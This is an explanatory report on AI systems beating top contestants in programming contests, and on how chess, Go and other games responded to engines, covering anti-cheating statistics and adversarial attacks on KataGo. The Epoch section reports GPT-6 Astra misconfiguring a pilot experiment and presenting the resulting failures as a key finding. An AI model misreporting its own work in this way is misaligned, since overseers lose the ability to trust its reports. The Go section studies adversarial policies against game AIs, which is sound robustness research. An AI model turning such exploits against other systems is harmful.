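The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent in August. It had 375 contestants from 92 countries and territories (Zhong, *IOI 2026*, 2026). Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 of 600 points (Xinhua, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). Nvidia ran its own AI system on the problems during the contest, before they were public, and it scored 535.4. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues know of no earlier AI system that outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026).

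The system had the same time limits and submission platform as the contestants, and no internet access. It was not an official entrant, and the IOI did not supervise the run. Nvidia used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at once, and Ficek and colleagues say the system and the contestants did not have equal resources.

OpenAI had used general models in the contests it entered in 2025, but Nvidia built a specialized one. It further trained its largest general model, which has 550 billion parameters, on contest solutions written by another model, GLM-5.2. It then ran the specialized model in a loop called GenCorrect, which makes careful use of the IOI's scoring rules.

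In each round the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the loop submits ten. To avoid submitting near-copies, the loop first chooses ten programs that differ from one another. It starts with one program and repeatedly adds the candidate whose highest similarity to any program already chosen is lowest. For example, suppose two programs are already chosen. Candidate P has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to them, and candidate Q has 0.5 and 0.6. The loop adds Q because P is nearly a copy of the first program. Each remaining candidate then joins the group of the chosen program it most resembles, and the loop submits the program that looks best in each group.

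The judge returns a score for every subtask, and the loop records the best score on each, as the IOI does. The next round's prompt includes these scores and three earlier programs. The loop picks the three to keep the solved subtasks, work on the unsolved ones, and preserve some variety. Five rounds of ten submissions use up the limit of fifty.

Ficek and colleagues tested a general version of the model on the 2025 IOI problems. Its average score rose from 343.9 points after one round of feedback to 502.0 after five, passing the gold threshold of 438.3. The gain on the 2025 ICPC problems was much smaller, from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6. They suggest that this is because the ICPC judge only accepts or rejects a program, which gives the model less information than a score for every subtask.

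For the live run, Nvidia changed the fifth round. The model wrote 1,000 candidate programs instead of 200, along with programs to generate test inputs and others to check that the inputs were valid. The system ran every candidate on 100 valid inputs and used a scoring script the model had written to choose the last ten submissions.

To fit all this into five hours a day, Nvidia stored the model's numbers in a coarser format. This cut its score from a single try at the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the points, but made it 3.7 times as fast. The extra programs it could write in the time more than made up for their slightly lower quality. The full procedure allows 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 for the whole contest. In Nvidia's earlier tests, each program took an average of about 84,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and code, so the whole contest would use roughly 900 million.

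The margin over Xu was 37 points, and chance could have changed the order. Ficek and colleagues later ran the standard version of the loop five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the weakest run would have finished just behind Xu. All five were far above the gold threshold of 361.12.

The ICPC has not held a World Finals since Baku. UC Santa Barbara (2026), which had qualified a team, said in April that the next one would run from 15 to 29 November in Dubai, but the ICPC now lists it for 4 to 9 April 2027.

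## What does a win over the best contestants show about a machine?

The problems at these events were new, so the winning systems could not just recall published solutions. They had to pick suitable techniques, combine them correctly and write a fast program. Employers who recruit from the top of the rankings assume that a person who can do this will be good at other programming too. By late 2026 there was enough evidence from ordinary programming work to check whether this is also true of machines.

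### The case for general reasoning

Much of the evidence that a win reflects general reasoning ability comes from how OpenAI built its entries for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The model it trained specially for the 2024 IOI did far worse than the general reasoning models it entered in 2025. If contest strength came mainly from training for contests, the specialised model should have had the advantage.

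The comparison is loose because the general models were also a year newer. A model not trained for a particular event may still have been trained on many similar problems. Yang and colleagues publish their training data, which draws on about 165,000 distinct programming tasks from sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder, but OpenAI publishes no such list.

Machines improved at mathematics over the same period, but that isn't clear evidence of one underlying ability. Yang and colleagues' small model earned 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and gold-level scores on the IOI and ICPC problems. Nvidia had applied one method to both subjects, and the training included 4.4 million worked examples of competition mathematics, so the result doesn't show that skill in one subject produced skill in the other.

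Open research problems are better evidence than contest wins, since no training set contains their solutions. OpenAI's paper *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-open mathematical problems. The model also scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers.

*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a comparable test in computer science. Berkeley researchers took the code behind 48 published papers and deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution. An AI agent gets five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that outperforms the original. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 managed this on 28 tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 26 and GPT-6 Astra on 22. This goes well beyond contest problems, because the agents work inside real research code and compete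 with specialists who had far longer than five hours. As in a heuristic contest, though, a measured score decides who did better.

### What contests leave out

A contest statement contains everything the entrant needs, and the judge decides within seconds whether a program is correct. A programmer at work more often gets a few sentences about what somebody wants and has to fit the solution into a large body of existing code with unwritten conventions. Whether the result is good depends on the people who will have to maintain it.

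Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) argues that most coding benchmarks have the same form as programming contests. In one of its examples, from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a well-known test for AI agents, the task is to write a faster replacement for part of a graph library. The prompt lists the features to leave out and describes both hidden checks, including the required 5,000-fold speed-up.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built FrontierCode to measure what such tasks miss. More than twenty maintainers of open-source projects each spent over 40 hours per task, writing realistic requests for their own projects and criteria for judging the answers. Some criteria cover things the request never mentions, which would be a fault in a contest problem. For example, a request may report a bug in one piece of code when a parallel piece has the same bug, and a good programmer is expected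 to find and fix both.

When Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score to 49.1% in November, according to Anthropic's announcement.

These numbers are scores, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the pass rate and the score separately. A solution passes if it meets every blocking criterion, meaning that it has no fault for which a maintainer would reject it. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and one that passes scores a weighted share of all the criteria. If a model passes 60% of the tasks and earns 80% of the points on those, its score is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. No solution can earn more than 100%, so the pass rate is always at least as high as the score. Fable 5.2 therefore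 passed about half of the tasks or more, which is better than the headline score suggests but still far below what the same generation of models achieves in contests.

The gap between models also depends on the kind of task. Gemini 4 Argon came within two tasks of Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCS 2, where a measured score decides the result, but on FrontierCode 2.0 it scored 26.3%, against 45.5% for Opus.

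Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a higher standard by testing whether models could do its own work. In October it gave six models eleven tasks taken from its staff's jobs, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that an employee who handed in any of these results would have had to revise it or start again.

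The models' mistakes were often errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart. In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

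Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and none met Epoch's standard on any task. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the six included the two models that top Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

"None on any task" is less absolute than it sounds, because Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task in the October round. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks always makes models look somewhat worse than they are. Epoch's work is also mostly research and communication, so the study is only indirect evidence about software.

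Contest results are also a poor guide to which leading model is best at software. OpenAI's systems won at the ICPC and in both AtCoder finals. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but only 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on their benchmark of professional work but call it bad at software engineering.

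Among small models the split is wider. Yang and colleagues report that their model scored 439 points on the 2025 IOI problems, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which is about the same size, scored 349. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, Qwen3.5 led by 69.2% to 50.2%. That test has known flaws, including problems that models may have seen in training, but these seem unlikely to explain a 19-point gap.

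A contest win is good evidence that a machine can find and code a method for a new and precisely stated task, and the research results suggest that this ability extends well beyond contests. A win is much weaker evidence that the machine can work out what somebody wants when the request is incomplete. Contests don't test this skill in people either, but human winners have usually learned it elsewhere.

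### The problems machines failed in 2025

Contest setters ask a narrower question, whether any type of problem still favours people. In June 2025, several types seemed to. Zheng and colleagues tested twenty models on LiveCodeBench Pro, with one try per problem and no tools. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems and 53% of the medium ones. No model solved any of the hard problems, those rated above 3000.

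The models' results varied a lot by problem type. They did well on problems that call for a standard technique or a long, orderly derivation, but badly on those that depend on a single observation, such as the colouring game with its repeating table. Most models rated below 1500 on game theory and on problems that ask for a construction with given properties. They also tended to miss special cases. On interactive problems, where the program sends queries to the judge and adapts to the replies, o4-mini-high rated about 1500, compared with 2116 overall. People of a given rating performed much more evenly across the types.

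A team of olympiad medallists examined 125 rejected programs by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by people of similar rating to see why models failed. The model made 34 more errors than the people in the basic idea of the algorithm, but 25 fewer in turning an idea into code. Its programs also failed even on the sample inputs printed in the problem statement in 45 more cases than the people's did.

That last figure reflects the fact that o3-mini could not run its code and the people could. Other weaknesses also shrank when the conditions changed. With ten tries per problem instead of one, the rating of o4-mini at its medium setting rose from 1793 to 2334, and game theory, greedy methods and case work were among the problem types that gained most. On such problems a contestant can often guess the pattern and submit it to see whether it is right. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several tries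 and a terminal, and Zheng and colleagues attributed most of the remaining difference to the tools. With a terminal, a model can test a guess against a slow but simple program, as o3 did with its IOI solutions. Even with ten tries, o4-mini solved none of the hard problems, but less than a year later GPT-5.2 was solving some of a newer hard set.

### Designing a task against machines

Board games offer a precedent. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed Arimaa in 2002 to be easy for people to learn and hard for computers to play. It uses an ordinary chess set, and a player wins by getting one of the weakest pieces, a rabbit, to the far side. Each turn consists of up to four steps, which the player can divide among several pieces. A typical position allows about 17,000 different turns, compared with about 35 moves in chess. Looking ahead one turn for each side therefore means considering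 nearly 300 million continuations (17,000 × 17,000). A chess program reaches that number only when it looks between five and six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Players also choose their own starting arrangement, so a program can't rely on stored openings.

Syed had made the game hard for exhaustive search, and he offered 10,000 dollars for a program that could beat strong players on ordinary hardware before 2020. Programs failed for about a decade. In 2015 Sharp, written by David Wu, won the challenge match by seven games to two. Sharp still searched ahead, but it avoided the need for exhaustive search by ranking the possible turns using patterns learned from experts' games and spending little time on the unpromising ones.

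Unlike Syed, contest setters can invent a new task every time. The organisers of the 2026 AtCoder heuristic final did so, and the human finalists still lost badly. Understanding AI concludes that this was probably the last time people had a realistic chance in such a contest. One result does not prove that no task would suit people better, but AtCoder's organisers know their finalists and the format extremely well, so they were well placed to find one.

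A trial from November 2026 concerns the type of problem that models failed the year before. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, starts from a top-division Codeforces round held on 21 November. Of the 519 contestants, only the winner, Kevin114514 (rated 3659), solved problem E2, ten minutes before the end of the two-hour round. Ten others, including those who finished second and third, submitted programs that failed.

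In the problem, two players each have a collection of pieces of various sizes. On a turn, a player either passes or uses one of their pieces to hit one of the opponent's. The smaller piece is removed, or both are if they are equal. A player who runs out of pieces loses. The program must work out who wins if both play their best, and there are far too many possible sequences of moves to try them all.

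Five days after the round, the reporters gave the problem to three models, with no internet access and a single prompt each. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12 and a half minutes and Google's Gemini 4 Neon after 15 and a half. Both found the same rule. The player whose largest piece is bigger wins, and if the largest pieces are equal, the player with more of them wins. For instance, if one player has a 5 and the other has nothing above 4, the 5 can remove every opposing piece and nothing can remove it. The program needs a finer analysis only when both comparisons are tied.

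Claude Opus 5.5 returned no solution on its first run. After seven and a half minutes of reasoning, it produced a command to write a brute-force program and check its guess on the samples, but the command could not run because the reporters had switched off its tools. All three models had solved the round's problem D in under ten minutes, and 58 people solved that problem.

The reporters never submitted the programs to the Codeforces judge. They compared the programs' output with that of a brute-force solution on 10,000 small cases, with at most four pieces a side. On larger cases they could check only that the two programs agreed, so both could share a mistake that appears only in big games. The machines also had one problem to solve, while the people had seven. Even so, the problem requires an observation about a game, and almost everyone in a strong field failed to solve it.

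Setters could make problems even harder, but a problem that only one person in 519 solves already does little to rank the other 518. Problems that are hard for machines and moderate for people would be more useful, but none of these cases includes one. Instead, setters unintentionally produce problems that are easier for machines than for people. In Codeforces Global Round 29, in September 2025, more entrants solved problem G, worth 4,500 points, than problem F, worth 3,000, because some were using language models against the rules. Many honest entrants saw the solve counts, assumed G was easy and skipped F.

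Um_nik, who coordinated that round, wrote afterwards that the Codeforces rules for authors and coordinators do not require problems to be resistant to language models, and that he doubted they ever would. He thought it was enough that the rules forbid using the models. He accepted that some problems will be easy for a machine and that some people will cheat with one, and said honest contestants should trust their own judgement of a problem over the number of people who have solved it.

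Some people in the thread doubted that setters had always worked this way. One commenter said they had seen interesting ideas for medium-difficulty problems turned down because a model could solve them. A coordinator replied that he had never rejected a problem for that reason and wouldn't know which problems were AI-proof anyway.

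## What happened to chess tournaments after engines won?

Chess organisers faced this situation about two decades before programming contest organisers did. They could not set harder problems, because every game of chess starts from the same position. They left the game unchanged and tried to stop players from using engines, the programs that play chess and evaluate positions. This has become harder as engines have improved and computers have shrunk.

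### From Deep Blue to a phone

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat Deep Blue, a supercomputer IBM had built to play chess, 4–2 in 1996. He lost the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½, though some people thought the conditions had favoured the machine. In 2002 and 2003, three matches between leading players and programs on ordinary computers ended in draws. In late 2006, the program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, by then world champion, 4–2. Nobody has staged a major match of this kind since.

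In August 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, an engine running on an HTC mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Its performance rating was 2898, above the highest rating any person had reached by then. The field was modest by grandmaster standards, so the exact rating means little, but from then on a player could carry an engine of grandmaster strength on a phone.

Engines moved to their own competitions. The World Computer Chess Championship had existed since 1974, and the online Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) began in 2010. TCEC's organisers choose the opening moves because the engines would otherwise draw most of their games. People kept playing each other without engine help, except in correspondence chess and a few other events that allow it.

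### Adjournments, openings and the evaluation bar

For most of the twentieth century, a game still unfinished after about five hours stopped for the night. The player whose turn it was sealed a written move in an envelope, which the arbiter kept until play resumed, so neither player had all night to choose a move in a known position. Both sides analysed the position overnight with their helpers.

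Engines undermined this arrangement well before they could beat a world champion. An overnight helper only has to catch tactical mistakes and calculate endgames reliably, and programs could do much of that by the early 1990s. Results would have depended partly on who had the better computer. Top events dropped adjournments during the 1990s and finished each game in one sitting, usually with some extra time for every move. Players now reach difficult endgames tired and without outside advice. FIDE's *Arbiters Manual 2025* (2025), the international chess federation's handbook for referees, still includes guidelines for adjourned games.

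Organisers could not deal with opening preparation in the same way, because it happens at home. Players have always studied openings, but with an engine they can check a new idea in minutes and memorise the best replies, sometimes for twenty moves or more. Their opponents use the same engines and often know the same replies, so a game can reach a level position before either player has had to think. In the 2018 world championship, Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve of their slow games, and Carlsen won the title in faster tiebreak games.

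One answer is Chess960, which the former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced in 1996. The pieces on the back row start in a random order, except that the bishops must stand on opposite colours and the king must stand between the rooks. Each bishop has four squares of its colour, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 arrangements. The queen can go on any of the six squares left, and the two knights can occupy the remaining five in ten ways. The last three squares must hold rook, king and rook, in that order, so there are 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 possible starting positions.

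Chess960 players learn which of the 960 starting positions they will get only shortly before the game, so memorising an opening for any one position is almost useless. Chess960 remained a side event for a long time. Its main early venue was a festival in Mainz, Germany, which also held a Chess960 championship for computers. FIDE's General Assembly approved plans for a separate Chess960 rating system at its 2026 meeting in Samarkand, according to ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026). A separate system makes sense because a player who depends on preparation may be much weaker at Chess960.

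Shorter games are another response, though their effect on preparation is less clear. A player who has memorised twenty moves spends almost no time on them, and the time saved matters more in a shorter game. But people make more mistakes in fast games, so a small opening advantage is less likely to last and a draw is less likely.

FIDE is also moving to shorten some of its slow games. ChessBase's *FIDE General Assembly adopts resolution on shorter time controls* (2026) reports that the FIDE Council plans to make "60+30" a standard time limit for classical chess, the slow form of the game, after a proposal from Iceland's federation. Each player would get 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, or 90 minutes in total for a 60-move game. The Council is also considering wider use of 45+30. Shorter games make a tournament cheaper and easier to fit into a weekend, so FIDE could have wanted this change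 even without engines.

Engines also changed what spectators see. Broadcasts now show an evaluation bar next to the board, part white and part black, which moves as an engine's opinion of the position changes. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, describes one such measure. The engine estimates how many of 1,000 games from this position White would win and how many would be drawn, then calculates

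(wins + ½ × draws) / 1000

With 300 wins and 500 draws in 1,000 games, the value is 0.55, a slight advantage for White. The evaluation bar lets a beginner follow a world championship game and notice a mistake before the players do. But it can make a reasonable move look foolish, because it drops whenever a player misses the engine's choice, even if hardly anyone could have found that move. It also gives everyone watching information that would help the players.

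### How little help is enough

A cheater does not need an engine's help for the whole game. Keren measured the value of a few engine moves by having Stockfish, the most popular engine, play against itself at a reduced strength of 1500, roughly that of a club player. A near-full-strength version, set to 3190, could choose a limited number of White's moves. Each average score came from a million games, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as ½.

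Without help, White scored 0.515 on average. One engine move at a random point made no real difference (0.512), and five random moves raised the score only to 0.585. Timing mattered much more. Keren's best method used an engine move only when it estimated that the move would improve White's final result more now than at the best opportunity likely to come later. One well-timed move raised the score to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. By the Elo formula, those gains are worth about 140 and 255 rating points.

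These figures don't apply directly to grandmasters, who make fewer large mistakes for an engine to prevent. But a grandmaster may need only a signal that the position contains a move worth finding, since a strong player with time on the clock can often find it.

Suspicion alone can disrupt a match. During the 2006 world championship, Veselin Topalov's team alleged that Kramnik was getting computer help in his private bathroom. Kramnik refused to play the fifth game in protest and forfeited it, then resumed the match under protest and won the title in a rapid tie-break.

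### FIDE's rules since 2014

FIDE and the Association of Chess Professionals set up a joint anti-cheating committee in 2013. The committee's *Proposal* (2014) argued that cheating was less common than people thought, but that suspicion of it was damaging the game. It recommended a permanent commission, protection levels for different kinds of tournament, and statistical screening of games.

New Laws of Chess took effect on 1 July 2014 (All India Chess Federation, *Senior Arbiter Examination 2017*, 2017). They banned phones from the playing venue, and a player who brought one in lost the game. Arbiters could also inspect a player's clothes and bags in private. The committee wanted a milder rule for amateurs, who often come straight from work, that would let them bring a phone to the venue but not have it on them during play, even switched off.

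The current rules date from November 2024. FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) put world championships, other top events and tournaments with more than €100,000 in prizes at the highest of three levels. National championships and events with at least €15,000 in prizes are at the second level. All other rated tournaments are at the third, where organisers should use at least one security device, such as a metal detector, thermal camera or Bluetooth scanner. For now, the measures are compulsory only at FIDE's world events and at events that receive FIDE money, so security at an ordinary weekend tournament still depends mostly on its organisers.

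Officials at large events also use non-linear scanners, which detect the semiconductors in a device even when it is switched off, according to The Bridge's coverage of the 2025 World Cup. FIDE scanned every player and team captain before each round of the 2024 Olympiad (FIDE, 2024). The European Chess Union's *European Anti-cheating rules* forbid players at its main championships to use their own pens or watches.

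The same rules delay the internet broadcast by 15 minutes, so a helper at home with an engine usually sees each position after the player has moved. The rules also separate players from spectators, because the delay doesn't stop an accomplice in the hall.

Some organisers think anti-cheating measures have gone too far. In ChessBase's *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play*, Pein, an English chess organiser, accepts delayed broadcasts but argues that there has been hardly any cheating at FIDE events and that other measures have got "completely out of hand". His example is a soundproofed corridor at the 2022 Olympiad, patrolled by officials, where players went for coffee. The low number of cases fits his view, but it would also be low if the measures were working.

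Some cheating cases have been proven. In October 2024, Chessdom reported that the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko had been caught with a phone at the Spanish team championship. FIDE banned him until October 2026, with a further year suspended, and took away his grandmaster title.

### Comparing a player's moves with an engine's

When officials find no device, the moves may be the only evidence of cheating. FIDE has approved one statistical method, developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. It relies on stronger players choosing the engine's top-ranked move more often. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) reports that a player rated 1400 matches the engine on about 39% of moves, a player rated about 2100 on 50%, and a player rated 2800 on 61%. The range is narrow because in many positions almost everybody finds the best move.

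The first of the method's two stages is a quick screening test that compares a player's matches and errors with the average for that rating, by default from move 9 to move 60. Regan reports the result as if it were the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, with 50 as the expected score and 5 as the standard deviation, the usual size of a chance difference. A score of 65 is three standard deviations above the expected score, which happens to about one honest player in 750.

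The full test takes hours for each game because it considers every position separately. For position i, a model estimates the probability r_i that a player of this rating would choose the engine's top move. If the player matched the engine M times, the result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations above expectation, as Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, set out:

z = (M − sum of r_i) / √(sum of r_i × (1 − r_i))

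Suppose a player rated 2100 matches the engine on 230 of 400 moves. The average rate of 50% would give 200 matches, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10, so the player is three standard deviations above average and has a screening score of 65.

The full test might show that 100 of those moves were almost forced, each with a 0.95 probability of matching the engine's choice, and that the other 300 were difficult, each with a probability of 0.4. The expected number of matches is then 95 + 120 = 215 and the standard deviation is about 8.8, so z is only 1.7. About one honest player in 23 would score that high. Regan says the full test often clears players in this way. ChessBase describes an early case in which he confirmed that a player's moves had matched an engine's unusually often, then showed that many of them were forced and the rest were normal.

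Testing more players also makes it more likely that one of them will get a high score by chance. Regan estimates that FIDE events with prizes produce nearly 100,000 player results a year. The table shows how many of 100,000 honest results would pass each threshold by chance, and how FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) use it.

| z-score | Honest results above it, per 100,000 | Use in FIDE's rules |
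|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | about 620 | Can support other evidence |
| 4.00 | about 3 | None |
| 4.25 | about 1 | Presumption of cheating online |
| 5.00 | about 0.03 | Presumption of cheating in person |

Above the last two thresholds, the accused player has to prove their innocence. A threshold of 4.00 for in-person games would flag about three honest players a year. Regan puts the rate of cheating in person at about one in 10,000, so about ten of 100,000 results would come from cheats. Even if the test caught all ten, roughly a quarter of the players it flagged would be innocent. Online, he estimates that up to one player in 50 cheats, so the same test would catch up to 2,000 cheats along with the three honest players. This is why FIDE accepts a lower threshold online.

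The test would miss many cheats. A player who takes two engine moves in each of nine games, and otherwise plays normally, adds at most 18 matches over 360 moves. The standard deviation is about 9.5, so the z-score rises by at most about 1.9. This is below even the 2.50 that FIDE accepts as supporting evidence, yet in Keren's experiment two moves a game were enough to win most of the points. FIDE also combines the match count with two other tests, one of which measures the size of a player's errors and should be more sensitive to a cheat who uses the engine to avoid big mistakes.

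Turk and Polson point to another gap in the z-score, which adds up the matches with the engine's moves and ignores their order. A cheat can keep it normal by using the engine in hard positions and playing slightly worse elsewhere. Their own test checks for play that improves just after the position becomes difficult, and it accumulates evidence across games while limiting false alarms, however often officials check. In simulated matches of up to 60 games, it caught 98% of blatant cheats and 46% of moderate ones, missed nearly all the subtle ones, and flagged none of 400 honest players. They tested it only on artificial games, so its accuracy with real players is unknown.

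### Accusations

The best-known dispute began in September 2022, when Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Carlsen at a tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day. Later that month he resigned an online game against Niemann after one move. He then said publicly that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted. Niemann had admitted cheating in online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person.

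FIDE's president at the time, Arkady Dvorkovich, said that Carlsen could have handled the matter better and that FIDE was prepared to investigate, according to Chess.com's *Dvorkovich Criticizes Carlsen, Tasks Fair Play Committee To Investigate*. In October, Chess.com, the largest online chess site, published a report alleging that Niemann had cheated in more than a hundred online games. According to Time, the report cited Regan to support some of its conclusions. Two weeks later, Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and another player for defamation, seeking $100 million. His lawsuit also cited Regan's analysis.

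A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in June 2023, and the parties announced a settlement that August. Chess.com let Niemann play on its site again and stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that Niemann had cheated in the St. Louis game.

FIDE's rules also penalise unfounded accusations. Complaints must be in writing, and FIDE treats a complaint as unfounded if it rests only on somebody playing better than their rating. In July 2026 the federation suspended Kramnik, whom Topalov's team had accused twenty years earlier, for at least a year. Kramnik had accused the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky of cheating (ABC News, *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating*, 2026). FIDE's ethics commission found that Kramnik had made false or unjustified accusations in public and had engaged in bullying. It dismissed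 several other charges, including that he had damaged FIDE's reputation.

### Cheating online

Online, players usually compete from home and can open an engine in another browser tab, and the numbers are much larger. Chess.com closed 130,000 accounts for breaking its fair-play rules in March 2026, including those of 18 titled players, according to that month's *Fair Play Update* (2026). In January it had closed 152,000, or 0.52% of active users, after more than 1.2 million reports from players, according to the January *Fair Play Update* (2026). In early 2025 it was closing about 105,000 a month.

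These numbers count the accounts that Chess.com caught and closed, so they can rise because more people cheat, more people play or detection improves. Between December 2025 and January 2026, for example, the site gained about 800,000 monthly players. According to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, the company reviewed about 28,000 appeals against closures in the first three months of 2025 and granted 0.2% of them, or roughly 56.

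Chess.com checks games statistically for signs of cheating, and since September 2025 it has also required everyone in its prize events to run monitoring software called Proctor. Its *Fair Play Update* (2025) for November reported significantly fewer cases of cheating in those events since the requirement began. All but a couple of that month's 16 bans of titled players came from ordinary games, where Proctor was not required.

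## Did Go, shogi, poker and other games go the same way?

Chess players had decades to get used to engines as the programs improved from club level to world-champion strength, while Go players had about three years. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. Players remove from the board any group of the opponent's stones that they completely surround. A weaker player can start with two or more extra stones in place, and the number needed to make the game even is a rough measure of the gap in skill.

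### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, Zen, one of the strongest programs on sale, needed a three-stone head start to beat the Japanese professional Kobayashi Koichi. That same month, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 international titles, 4–1 without a handicap. Lee's one win came after three straight losses (Fortune, 2016). In *8 years later*, Lee admits that he had expected an easy victory.

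In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) still singles out move 37 of that match's second game. AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would normally have played lower, and DeepMind's model of human play gave a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would make the move. Early in 2017 an updated version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. That May it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0, and DeepMind withdrew it from competition.

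Professionals soon copied AlphaGo's openings. In the best-known example, one player has a stone on the fourth line from both edges of a corner, and the opponent invades where the two third lines cross. The invader can survive in the corner, but the first player gets a strong wall facing the centre. Teachers used to call this invasion a mistake early in the game because they thought the wall was worth more than the corner. AlphaGo's successors rated the early invasion more highly, and it became routine in professional Go.

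Other programs caught up quickly. In 2019 the Korean program HanDol beat Shin Jin-seo, then 18 and already one of South Korea's best players. He was the fifth professional to lose to it, according to Aju News. KataGo, a free program, came out the same year, and professionals now use it to analyze games and play against. Its main developer, David Wu, had earlier written Sharp, a program that plays the board game Arimaa.

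By July 2026 Shin was ranked first in the world, and he played KataGo three times in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of two stones at about 17 points. It also reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4½ points and the third by 11½. He tried to protect his lead and avoid fights, which are dangerous against a program because a person has to assume it has already calculated the consequences. In the second game he used a long, well-studied corner sequence to settle much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

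Observers had thought a single win for Shin would be a success, according to 华侨网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), because KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. Three games are too few to show that two stones is the right handicap, and with equal thinking time Shin would probably need more stones. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first person to defeat KataGo, but an American amateur had already beaten it repeatedly using a very different method.

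### Beating KataGo without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas most Go programs learn by playing against themselves. It learned only from its own side of the games, so it got better at finding that opponent's mistakes. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

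The attacking program lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. Even when it examined ten million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of the games.

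The same attacking program loses to novices, although it beats KataGo and KataGo would easily beat any novice. Elo ratings can't fit all three results because they put every player on a single scale. The attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo means odds of 36 to 1, or a rating about 620 points above KataGo's. A novice who beats the attacker would then have to be rated even higher.

One of Wang's colleagues, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method by studying the game records. *Human games*, the project's page of his results, lists 14 wins in 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS, which ran a version of KataGo. He also won after giving it nine extra stones. Pelrine called the method "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

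The weakness has been hard to remove. In December 2022, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the retrained KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. But when they trained the attacker further, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence, its win rate rose from zero to as much as 92%. They then trained attacker and defender alternately for nine rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, still won 81% of its games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. Changing the type of neural network did not help either.

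None of this is much use against a cheat. Pelrine said a person would easily spot the ring closing, so someone relaying KataGo's moves could ignore its advice at that point.

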